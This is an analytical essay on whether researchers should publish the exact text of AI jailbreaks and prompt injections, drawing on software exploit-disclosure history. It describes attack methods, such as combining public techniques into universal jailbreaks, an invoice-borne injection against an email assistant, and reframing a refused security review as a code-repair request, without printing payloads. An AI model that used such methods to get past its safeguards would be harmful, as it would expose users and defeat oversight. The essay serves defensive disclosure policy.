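*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is the best support for Miessler's second argument. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining only simple techniques that were already public. This appears to be the FAR.AI test that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

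If hundreds of jailbreaks exist for those two models, withholding the next one protects almost nobody from a specialist. The argument is weaker for the two models that resisted, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

The argument is weaker still for people without the skill. A beginner can know that the techniques are public without knowing which to combine, or how to recognise a near miss and improve on it. FAR.AI's testers did this work for a living, but a beginner with the finished text can skip it. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou (2025) describes a public competition in which participants got AI agents to break their rules in about one of every 25 chats. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so an attack copied from a different model would work roughly four to twelve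 times as often as a participant's average chat. This comparison is rough because the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. The participants were also probably better at this than a typical criminal, so the advantage for a beginner could be larger.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members in jailbreaking, to get help with faulty weapons and to design explosives. People with little technical background can apparently learn the technique, so withholding payloads will not keep jailbreaks from them. But the group had to arrange training, which a ready-to-paste prompt might have made unnecessary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say jailbreaks are easy to find, but they still consider it unsafe to post a powerful one openly, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the vendor blocks it.

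Secrecy has also failed to prevent rediscovery. Preamble, a security company, reported prompt injection privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). When it published that account on 22 September, less than five months later, others had already found the weakness and it was in the news. But they had rediscovered a class of weakness, which is much easier to find than a payload that gets past a well-defended product, because every application built in the same way has it. Still, an attacker doesn't need the identical payload, only one that works, so how long secrecy delays attackers depends on how many working payloads exist.

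More people may also use a payload than read the report that contains it. Google's February 2026 report describes Xanthorox, a toolkit sold on underground forums as a custom-built AI for hacking. It actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, with their safeguards bypassed. A seller like this can serve every customer with one working jailbreak, and the customers never have to see it. Google doesn't say how the sellers got theirs. If a seller took one from a research report, that payload could equip many attackers, most of whom would never have read the report or known what to do with it.

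### One payload as a source of others

Cox argues that a prompt is useful to attackers even after the vendor blocks it, because they can keep changing it until a version gets through. If she is right, a researcher who publishes the payload after the fix still helps attackers.

An attacker can learn more from a working text than from a description of the technique. By changing one part at a time and seeing when the attack stops working, the attacker can find out which parts matter. Someone starting from the technique alone may get only refusals at first, and a refusal gives little indication of what to change. The role-confusion experiments support the view that the wording carries information a summary loses, since attack texts worked far less often after a change of style alone.

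The same experiments show that most careless variants fail. The hackers in Google's January 2025 report changed only the last line of public prompts, and their attempts failed. Producing good variants takes either judgement or a program that tries thousands of them, and an attacker with such a program may not need a published text. Miessler holds this view, and it seems right for well-equipped attackers. The people most likely to benefit from a published payload as a starting point are those who can edit and test it but could not have written it themselves. Neither Cox nor Miessler estimates how many such people there are.

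### Three things that "patched" can mean

Cox's claim that these attacks can't be patched is true of only some fixes. The email assistant's vendor could respond to the invoice in three ways, and each would leave the attacker with different options.

| Fix | What the vendor does | What the attacker can still do | Value of the printed payload afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking one string | Rejects any document that contains [withheld text] | Reword the instruction | A starting point for variants |
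| Blocking a class | Trains a filter to catch hidden instructions in business documents | Look for wording that the filter misses | Little against this product, possibly a lot against others |
| Removing the weakness | Prevents the assistant from sending mail while it handles outside documents | Distort the summary that the employee receives | None for stealing the contract |

A vendor can quickly block one string, which stops people who paste the payload unchanged. Cox's remark about 50,000 prompts is a good objection to relying on blocking strings, since a vendor could keep adding them to a list forever.

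Vendors and researchers disagree about how hard it is to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google has said that it doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave counter that some methods let defenders block a class from a few examples. Both could be right if Google means removing the underlying weakness and the researchers mean stopping the attacks that currently exploit it. The second kind of fix matters more when deciding whether to publish, because it determines how long a printed payload and its close variants stay useful.

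A filter for a class of attacks can also block harmless text. When Google's researchers searched the web for injections, they got an overwhelming number of false positives, many from research papers, teaching material and security articles that discussed injection. A filter could likewise block an employee's request for the email assistant to summarise a security newsletter. A vendor can make the filter less sensitive, but more attacks will get through.

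No vendor has removed the weakness inside the model, where instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text. Adam Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Cox is right on this point. But the vendor can still prevent the assistant from sending the contract out of the mailbox by removing its ability to send, without changing the model.

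Such a design can have its own mistakes. Willison admired the design of Claude's web fetch tool, which Anthropic built to stop injected instructions from sending private data out, and then reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in it. A rule about where data may go is still easier for engineers to examine, because they can't check a model's response to every possible sentence.

Chatbot jailbreaks offer fewer chances of this kind, because a chatbot may have no permissions to take away. Cox's premise is therefore strongest for jailbreaks and weakest for injections against applications whose permissions the vendor or deployer can change.

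The kind of fix should also affect how long a researcher waits. An embargo normally ends when a fix is ready, but if the fix only blocks one string, the payload remains nearly as useful to a competent attacker. If the vendor has removed the assistant's permission to send mail, printing the payload does no further harm to that product's users, although customers of another assistant may still be exposed. If no real fix is ever likely, waiting doesn't make the payload safe to print, and Cox's premise becomes an argument for never printing it. Miessler uses the same premise to argue nearly the opposite, that people who have to live with an attack need to understand it. He is right, and that need supports publishing the technique and the controls that reduce the damage, but it doesn't by itself require publishing the exact wording.

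### Withholding the payload and publishing the method

AI researchers have no settled practice on publishing the exact text of attacks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red-teaming with the older kind, lists responsible disclosure among the things AI red-teaming lacks. Among recent jailbreak papers, *M2S* released its prompts, while *ADVERSA* withheld its own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a jailbreak paper in February 2026 after six weeks' notice and withheld its attack strings, its code and some details.

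These decisions differ in how much they hinder attackers as well as in how cautious they are. If a paper describes a procedure that reliably turns any forbidden request into a working jailbreak, leaving out the finished prompts delays an attacker by perhaps an afternoon, because anyone who can follow the procedure can make new ones. Leaving out the code as well delays the attacker longer, and leaving out a step that took the researchers months to work out may add more delay than all the other omissions combined. But if the technique is vague and success depends on finding unusual wording, most of the capability is in the exact text, and withholding it hinders attackers a lot.

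Before publishing, a researcher can check which case applies by asking a competent colleague who hasn't seen the payload to try to produce one from the redacted draft. If the colleague succeeds within an hour, the redaction stops only attackers who wouldn't spend an hour on it. If the colleague is still failing after two weeks, the missing text is worth withholding. The colleague should not be a world expert, because an expert could probably have produced a payload without the report.

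*AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (Cox, 2026), published in May 2026, describes a method Cox developed for testing AI systems, which she said attackers could use too. She said she published it because she had spent more than a year warning the heads of AI security companies, who ignored her. She added that attackers with enough computing power "most likely already have" done what she describes. This is Miessler's argument about attackers who already know, applied to a general method that, if it works as she claims, would be useful against far more systems than any one prompt. Her choice makes it hard to treat the absence of a payload as proof that a publication is safe, though it doesn't refute her earlier premises, since someone can consistently withhold strings and publish methods.

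AI models are also making it easier to turn a description into a working payload. Miessler says that he and many others can already get a model to build an automated attack program from a single request. If people without his experience become able to do the same, redacting a report will protect systems for less time, and the case for withholding the payload will weaken each year. The colleague who tries to reconstruct the payload should therefore be allowed to use any AI tools an attacker could get.

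### Published text as material for AI systems

AI companies, as well as attackers, will collect a printed payload. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* points out that companies train many models on text gathered from the internet, including blog posts, code and conference talks that explain how to attack systems. Its author had long believed that sharing such knowledge among professionals usually did more good than harm, provided they considered how prominently they published and for whom, but now doubts that this balance will last. A write-up that only a few hundred specialists would once have read can become part of a model that millions of people use.

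The concern that models will learn to write attacks from published payloads is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown. One payload among trillions of words may have no measurable effect, and vendors can also use published attacks to train models to resist them. A redacted report ends up in training data too, so including the payload adds only what a model learns from the example beyond the explanation. A large library of prompts sorted by target and success rate would probably teach a model more about writing attacks than a single string in an appendix.

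Attackers can get the benefit sooner by giving a model published material while they use it. Google's May 2026 report says that some were experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 software vulnerabilities, reported to a Chinese bug-bounty platform between 2010 and 2016. Loading the collection into a model helped it look for flaws as an experienced researcher would. Vulnerability reports that were nearly useless to a beginner in 2016 became useful once a model could read all of them and apply the relevant parts. Google's report also describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether proof-of-concept exploits worked. These cases involve ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks, but attackers could use a collection of jailbreak payloads in the same way.

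A printed injection may also affect an AI system that opens the report. Google's searchers dismissed the examples in articles and teaching material as benign because their writers meant no harm, but an assistant that can't reliably tell quoted instructions from real ones might still follow an example. The chance seems small if the payload requests a document that the reader doesn't have and gives a dead address as the destination. It is larger for a general instruction printed as plain text. An employee who asks the email assistant to summarize the researcher's report would be giving it the kind of input the report warns about.

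## What defenders can do only with the exact text

Some defensive work requires the exact text of a payload, not just a description of it. For most of this work, only a few people need the text, and the researcher can send it to them without publishing it.

| Use | Who needs the text | Does it have to be public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing the failure | The vendor, and sometimes a deployer with an unusual set-up | No |
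| Checking a fix | The vendor and an outside tester, who may be the researcher | No |
| Regression tests | Whoever maintains the product | No |
| Training a classifier | Vendors, makers of filters and academic researchers | Not for a large vendor, but academics often depend on public texts |
| Writing detection rules | Anyone who searches logs or scans incoming documents | Not if a security company supplies the rule |
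| Comparing models | Researchers who want to repeat each other's tests | Often, though old payloads may be enough |
| Proving the claim | Reviewers whom both sides trust | Only if there are no such reviewers |

### Reproducing a failure and testing the repair

The vendor's engineers first have to reproduce the attack. If they have only a description and their own version of the invoice text fails, they can't tell whether the flaw is gone or they chose the wrong words. With the researcher's text, they can run the same attack many times, which matters because an attack on an LLM may succeed on one run and fail on the next. They can then add one control at a time to see which one stops it.

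To check a fix, engineers need the original text and variants of it. The original alone is a poor test, because a vendor that has only blocked that exact string will pass. The researcher already has the text and can repeat the attack on the repaired product. If customers want more assurance than the vendor and the researcher can give, one more tester with a private copy would provide most of it.

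Once a fix works, engineers keep the attack as a regression test and rerun it after every change to check that the flaw has not reopened. The bug-bounty company 0din similarly tests jailbreaks from its catalogue on successive models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although 0din lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. Hall gives only the totals, so readers have to trust 0din, which also offers a scanning tool for AI systems. The fall may overstate Anthropic's progress if Anthropic trained its later models on some of the same jailbreaks. Publishing the catalogue would let others check the count, but it would also give attackers the 11 jailbreaks that still worked on Fable 5.

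### Training a filter from a few examples

A filter trained on a payload can recognise other attacks of the same kind. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how many examples this takes in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that no safeguard would stop every new jailbreak, and asked whether a vendor that had seen one succeed could quickly block the rest of its class.

The researchers took six known jailbreak strategies, including requests written in cipher and conversations that drift gradually towards a forbidden subject. They targeted GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a second model screening the user's input. For each strategy, they gave the defence one or a few successful attacks. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations that kept the example's style but asked for something else harmful. The researchers used the examples and imitations to update five kinds of defence.

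The best of the five defences retrained the screening model on the imitations together with harmless queries. After seeing one example of each strategy, it cut the average success rate of further attacks by 99.6%. The researchers also altered each strategy in a way the defence had not seen, for instance by switching to a different cipher. Success rates still fell by 93.6%, and the system refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. Without the imitations, the average success rate across both tests was about 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the defence had all of them.

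These results cover old models and six familiar strategies. The researchers chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep making new ones. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence learns may find ways around it. They also say that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can do great harm, since the first attack must succeed before anyone can learn from it.

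The experiments strongly support giving the vendor the text quickly, but only weakly support printing it, because one private example would have been enough. Peng and colleagues themselves recommend private reporting and bug bounties so that vendors learn of jailbreaks in time. They did not test a defence given only a written description of each strategy. It might have worked fairly well, since the model that wrote the imitations began by summarising the strategy in its own words.

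The idea is now in commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated in this way since April 2026. When staff learn of a new jailbreak technique, they write a description and collect at least 30 examples. The system identifies what the examples have in common and generates about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. A new version is ready in 16 to 24 hours and takes about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are Sangfor's own figures, and some of the researchers work for the company.

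Sangfor's staff find their examples in customer reports, their own attack exercises, recent preprints and security forums. The last two are public, and a filter company with few customers would presumably depend on them more.

Filters need a steady supply of attack texts, though a vendor with a lot of traffic can get many of them from the attackers. *LlamaGuard-8B*, an open filter, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests in tests reported by *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) but did much worse on kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found, using chatbot prompts from 2023, that a detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

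Retraining the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human ones, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand. This worked because most jailbreaks changed slowly. To catch completely new ones, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that extracts a suspected jailbreak from a user's message, attaches it to other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. The monitor needs the jailbreak's exact text, which it gets from the attacker's message. Both methods assume the attacker isn't trying to evade them.

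Piet and colleagues could not get a vendor's private traffic for this research. They built much of their dataset from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes another defence that takes its example prompts from widely used public datasets. The defence also searches for new papers on jailbreaks and stores a summary of each method, which it could still do if a paper explained its technique but withheld its prompts. Academic defenders benefit from public payloads, but much of their work can use texts that have been public for years.

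### Comparing models on the same attacks

To find out which of two models is harder to jailbreak, a researcher has to attack both in the same way, because otherwise a difference in results may come from the attacks. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, archives the texts of jailbreaks for this reason. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the archive is meant to make results reproducible and give researchers a stable basis for comparison.

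This use is a good reason for public release, because other scientists must be able to repeat a comparison before they rely on it. Ming and colleagues complain that people who publish new attacks seldom release test data for them, and have put nine of their own test sets online. But good scores on a fixed set of attack strings can overstate a model's robustness. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two attacks that adapted after each failure defeated both defences they faced.

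Old payloads are safer to archive but less useful for testing current products, since vendors have had time to train on them. Fresh payloads would make a better test for a few weeks, but during that time anyone who downloaded them could use the highest-scoring ones in attacks.

### Bargury's case for treating injections like malware

In April 2025, the security researcher Michael Bargury argued in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that private reporting is the wrong way to handle most prompt injections. Vendors ask researchers to report each working prompt privately, as they would an ordinary software flaw. But Bargury thinks nobody can fix prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one prompt, he says, another will appear, often on the same day, and customers who hear that the first is "fixed" will think they are safer than they are.

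He thinks an agent's vulnerability comes from a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can use any ability it has for serving its user, so a vendor that adds abilities also adds risk. Customers have to live with that choice, and they can't judge it without vivid examples of what might go wrong. He also doesn't expect vendors to hold back powerful features unless the public is watching. He would reserve vulnerability disclosure for mistakes in the agent's architecture, such as a risk the vendor took without realising it.

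Cox shares that premise but wants researchers to keep their prompts private. He and Bargury disagree about how scarce working prompts are. If Bargury is right that a new one turns up every day, publishing a prompt helps attackers very little, and secrecy mostly keeps customers uninformed.

However, a steady supply of new prompts also makes each one less useful to defenders. The useful fact for a company is that the assistant will send files out on a stranger's instructions, which a recording or a description of the architecture can convey. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published a report every day on flaws in AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot among the products covered in the first half of the month. Customers can learn from that list that the problem isn't confined to one careless vendor, whether or not the payloads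 are printed.

Bargury compares injections with malware. He writes that nobody reports each new piece of malware privately to Microsoft or Apple, and that defenders share it publicly as soon as they can, "or rather its hash". A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so a company can use it to check its computers for a known virus. Sharing a hash is closer to publishing a redacted report than to printing a payload, because a hash does not run and nobody can practically rebuild the virus from it.

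Hashes would not work nearly as well for injections as for viruses. If an attacker replaces the researcher's email address in the invoice with another, the hash no longer matches. A small change to a virus also changes its hash, but rewording a sentence takes less skill than rewriting a program.

A detection rule that looks for several features of the text would catch more. In the rapid-response experiments, one of the five defences had a language model write search patterns from the examples. This defence cut the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but it lost more of its effect on altered attacks than the retrained filter did. Publishing such a rule can give away part of the payload, because the rule lists words or structures to look for. A security company could instead load the rule into its customers' mail scanners without showing it to them, though determined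 attackers might still work it out by testing.

### The Fable 5 episode

The remaining reason to share an attack's text is to prove that it works. Outsiders had trouble checking two separate claims, made in June 2026, that someone had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 used separate classifiers to detect dangerous requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Soon after, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have defeated the restrictions and posted screenshots of answers about topics like hacking and explosives. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer.

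Anthropic disputed the claim. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It also said that coaxing the model to continue after a refusal did not switch off the classifiers. An outsider could compare the answers with public sources, but a screenshot can't prove which model wrote an answer, and only Anthropic could check that in its records. With the exact prompts and settings, other researchers could have rerun the attack, although they would have had only three days.

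Researchers at Amazon had written a private report on a different method. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed it at Anthropic's request, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 and two other Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

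Redacting the report would hardly have helped, because any accurate description of the technique also gave away the payload. The request was one that programmers make every day, and it was short enough to fit in a headline.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites an unnamed source's claim that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion, and Amazon declined to give details. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same method. Anthropic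 disputed this, and the officials' evidence is not public.

Even the cause of the shutdown is uncertain. Hall blames Pliny's public jailbreak, while Anthropic blames the Amazon report. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says both had reportedly alarmed the administration.

The main technical dispute was whether the method gave attackers anything new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in that result.

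About 100 security professionals gave it some support by signing an open letter saying that several other models could review code in a similar way. They knew those models from their own work, and anyone could try a similar request on them. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so they could not have repeated the comparison on the same code. In her own account, she mentions scripts for testing repairs but no exploit. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, since trying the attack is a natural way to test a repair, but a reader without the report can't be sure.

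Moussouris had read the report and had the expertise to judge it, but that didn't settle the matter. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of her had annoyed the White House, where officials regarded her as a partisan Democrat. Both sides could have chosen reviewers and given them the prompts and test code without releasing the report to the public. Those reviewers could probably have compared the models in a few days.

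The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. His statement confirms the approval but not the test results.

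By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive. Moussouris had predicted in June that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this had happened. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model became. A public payload was useful here because, once the model returned, any programmer could make the request and see whether the new classifier blocked it.

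Anthropic afterwards proposed its severity scale and opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of this kind.

### Deployers whom no vendor can vet

The best argument for printing a payload is that many of the people who need it are unknown to the vendor. Miessler points out that large companies, startups and hobbyists are all building AI applications, and cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. A vendor could check the identity and purpose of a few hundred security firms and send them the text, but it could not do this for every school, clinic and two-person company that has connected an assistant to its mailbox. Moussouris similarly complains that most of the organisations that need Mythos 5's help will never qualify for access.

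These deployers can also use the exact text to test whether the attack works on their own assistant, with its particular settings and filters. A recording shows only that it worked on the researcher's account. An administrator may have to persuade a manager who likes having the assistant send mail. Seeing the assistant forward a dummy contract from the manager's own mailbox would probably convince them.

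There is no good evidence on how many small deployers would run such a test. They often have no security staff, which also makes them attractive to attackers who read the report. In the invented email example, printing the payload did more good than harm only if a large share of the companies protected themselves early. A small company could also skip the test and act on the redacted report.

The argument is strongest for deployers that run open-weight models on their own machines. They may have no vendor to watch their traffic, send them a new filter or tell them privately about the attack. If the researcher waits for a fix before publishing, these deployers may meanwhile have neither the fix nor a way to find out whether they need one.

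## What software security learned about publishing exploits

Software researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether to publish working exploits, and some have measured what happens after publication. Only some of their results apply to AI, because they come from products that vendors can usually fix.

### Why researchers stopped waiting for vendors

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a vulnerability told the vendor privately and waited. From 1988 they could also tell CERT (now CERT/CC), a new coordination centre that checked reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was ready. Bruce Schneier (2001) argued in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, since they faced no publicity until they produced a fix. Many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public,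 or ran smear campaigns against them even when the researchers had announced a flaw without giving the details.

Frustrated researchers began posting flaws to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Journalists wrote about them, and vendors rushed out patches. After about eight years, Schneier judged that full disclosure had helped much more than it had hurt. He had seen companies that used to belittle flaws start fixing them quickly. His firsthand observation is reasonable, but he had no comparison group, and vendors probably had other reasons to improve as more of their customers went online.

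He also gave an example of how secrecy affects customers. Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's HDCP, a system for encrypting digital video, but didn't publish it because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break "theoretical" and maintained that the system was still secure. Potential buyers had to trust either Ferguson or Intel. Outsiders were in much the same position during the dispute over Fable 5.

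Schneier used the term "window of exposure" for the danger a flaw poses over its lifetime. The danger rises when someone discovers the flaw and again as the news spreads. He thought it rose by orders of magnitude once someone wrote an automatic tool, because people could then exploit the flaw without understanding it. A patch reduces the danger but never to zero, since many people don't install it. On a graph of danger against time, the total exposure is the area under the curve. Supporters of secrecy try to reduce that area by keeping the danger low, while supporters of full disclosure try to shorten the time it lasts.

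### Culp's essay and the replies

Schneier was replying to Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed researchers for helping to arm the people who wrote five recent worms, programs that spread themselves from computer to computer. Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda had caused billions of dollars of damage within a year. Someone had published step-by-step instructions for attacking the flaws that each worm exploited, and some of the worms used the same file names and code as those instructions.

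This is better evidence of copying than anyone has produced for a published jailbreak or injection. It doesn't show that the worm writers would have failed without the published code. Culp accepted that some of them were clever and that worms would continue in any case, but he complained that publication let relative novices build very destructive ones.

He also denied that full disclosure had the benefits its supporters claimed. Administrators can protect a network by installing a patch or changing a setting, he wrote, and don't need to know how the flaw works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He argued that publication hadn't made users act, since few had installed the patches that vendors released long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. He warned that vendors would become less open about flaws if openness led to attacks.

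Culp still wanted researchers to publish, after working with the vendor, which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He also approved of tools that check whether a system has a flaw, provided that only a legitimate administrator could use them. In an interview the next month, which the University of Fribourg has preserved, he said he objected only to telling "bad guys" how to use the flaws against innocent people. His ideal advisory comes close to a redacted report but gives less detail about how the attack works.

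Some replies addressed Microsoft's motives more than Culp's evidence. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused the company of blaming others for its own mistakes and mocked the idea that it would promptly patch flaws that researchers reported privately. The Register (2001) noted that nearly all the incidents Culp discussed involved Microsoft, although he had also mentioned flaws in Linux and Solaris.

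Schneier's reply is more useful because it distinguishes between kinds of publication. He argued that a vendor can deny a flaw exists if the researcher publishes only a vague statement, and can call it theoretical if the researcher describes it without code. He accused Microsoft of doing both. He also thought demonstration code was the only way to check that a patch worked. But he agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. They disagreed mainly about demonstration code that takes skill to turn into an attack.

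The text that demonstrates a jailbreak is usually also an easy-to-use exploit, because anyone can paste it. Schneier's argument for demonstration code therefore supports giving the payload to people who will check the vendor's claims, but his objection to giving tools to "clueless teenagers" counts against printing it. He also opposed publishing flaws that were hard to fix in systems where an attack would do serious harm, such as air traffic control. By that rule, a universal jailbreak that produces dangerous answers and has no good fix would stay private.

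### Deadlines

Researchers eventually compromised by giving the vendor advance notice but setting a date for publication. In 2001 CERT allowed 45 days, although it told paying subscribers immediately. Microsoft proposed 30 days. Schneier liked the principle but worried about creating insiders who knew of flaws before everyone else.

Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google Project Zero (2019, since updated) says its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. In February 2015, the team began allowing 14 extra days for fixes that were nearly ready. From then until July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws with a 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 within the 90 days and another 238 within the extra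 14. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch.

These figures show that vendors can nearly always meet the deadline, but not how much faster the deadline makes them. Project Zero compared flaws in one vendor's product over seven years and found that the vendor had become 40% faster at fixing them, though it might have improved anyway. The team also says that some vendors handle its reports before other people's because the others have no deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying other fixes.

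Project Zero normally includes proof-of-concept code in the details it publishes after a fix. The team thinks this rarely helps attackers, because breaking into a modern phone or browser usually requires several exploits in sequence, and its code normally demonstrates only one. An attacker able to build the rest could probably have replaced the published part. The team makes an exception for complete chains, which attackers can quickly reuse. It also says that opportunistic attackers prefer to wait for design flaws and logic errors, because these take little extra work to exploit.

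Prompt injection and jailbreaks look much more like those design flaws than like one link in a chain, because the text from the invoice is enough to carry out the whole theft. A researcher who cites Project Zero as a precedent for printing that text would copy the team's practice without the condition that makes it fairly safe.

Another of Project Zero's rules would work badly for AI. When a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. The team and the vendor rarely disagree about how serious a flaw is, so a refusal usually means the flaw is minor. An AI vendor may refuse because it has no fix, or because it handles jailbreaks outside its disclosure programme, so its refusal doesn't mean the payload is harmless.

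### Announcing a flaw before describing it

A researcher can tell the public that a flaw exists without revealing how to exploit it. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of this approach, announcing that within about a week of each private report it would publish who received the report, which product it concerned, when the team sent it and when the 90-day deadline would end (Willis, 2025). Technical details and proof-of-concept code would stay private until the deadline.

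Willis wanted to shorten the delay he called the "upstream patch gap". After a chip company fixes a flaw in its driver, a phone maker must add the fix to its own software before customers can install it. With an early notice, the phone maker knows to ask the chip company what is coming. Willis expected the trial to draw more public attention to unfixed flaws but not to help attackers. He called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint". Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the trial in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

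Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) is a useful public record of the trial. On 3 November 2026 it listed 57 recent reports that vendors had closed, with a median fix time of 42 days. Only three had taken more than 90 days. Six flaws were past their deadlines and still unfixed, five of them in Android or Google's own Pixel phones. The oldest had been outstanding since 17 March.

But the page doesn't yet show whether the trial has shortened the patch gap. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero had no date for when protection first reached a user's device. The page also doesn't record attacks, so readers can't use it to confirm that the notices were harmless.

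Entries on the page are very broad. One lists "Apple" and "Image Codecs", which covers a lot of code. A case reported by PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, gives a reason to be careful with narrower notices. In July 2026, before releasing the details, researchers said publicly that they had found a way to run code through Fastjson, a software library. Other people started looking, and working exploits appeared before the full write-up. Readers learned from the announcement that the search was worth the effort and where to begin, which is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

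For the email assistant, an early notice on Project Zero's model would give only the vendor, the product and two dates. Customers could then ask questions, but they wouldn't know to restrict outgoing mail. Naming the boundary as well would make the notice much more useful to them, but it would also give attackers a much better idea of where to look. Project Zero can keep its notices vague because the companies it wants to reach can get the details from their supplier, but small deployers of an AI product often have nobody to ask.

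### What disclosure does to patches and attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested the old complaint that vendors act only under pressure, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which suggests that a good coordinator can speed up a fix too.

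The result supports disclosing that a flaw exists, or credibly threatening to, but it is not evidence about publishing exploit code in particular. Selection may also explain part of the 29 days, because researchers choose which flaws to publish at once. They might choose flaws that are easy to fix or already under attack, which vendors would have patched quickly anyway.
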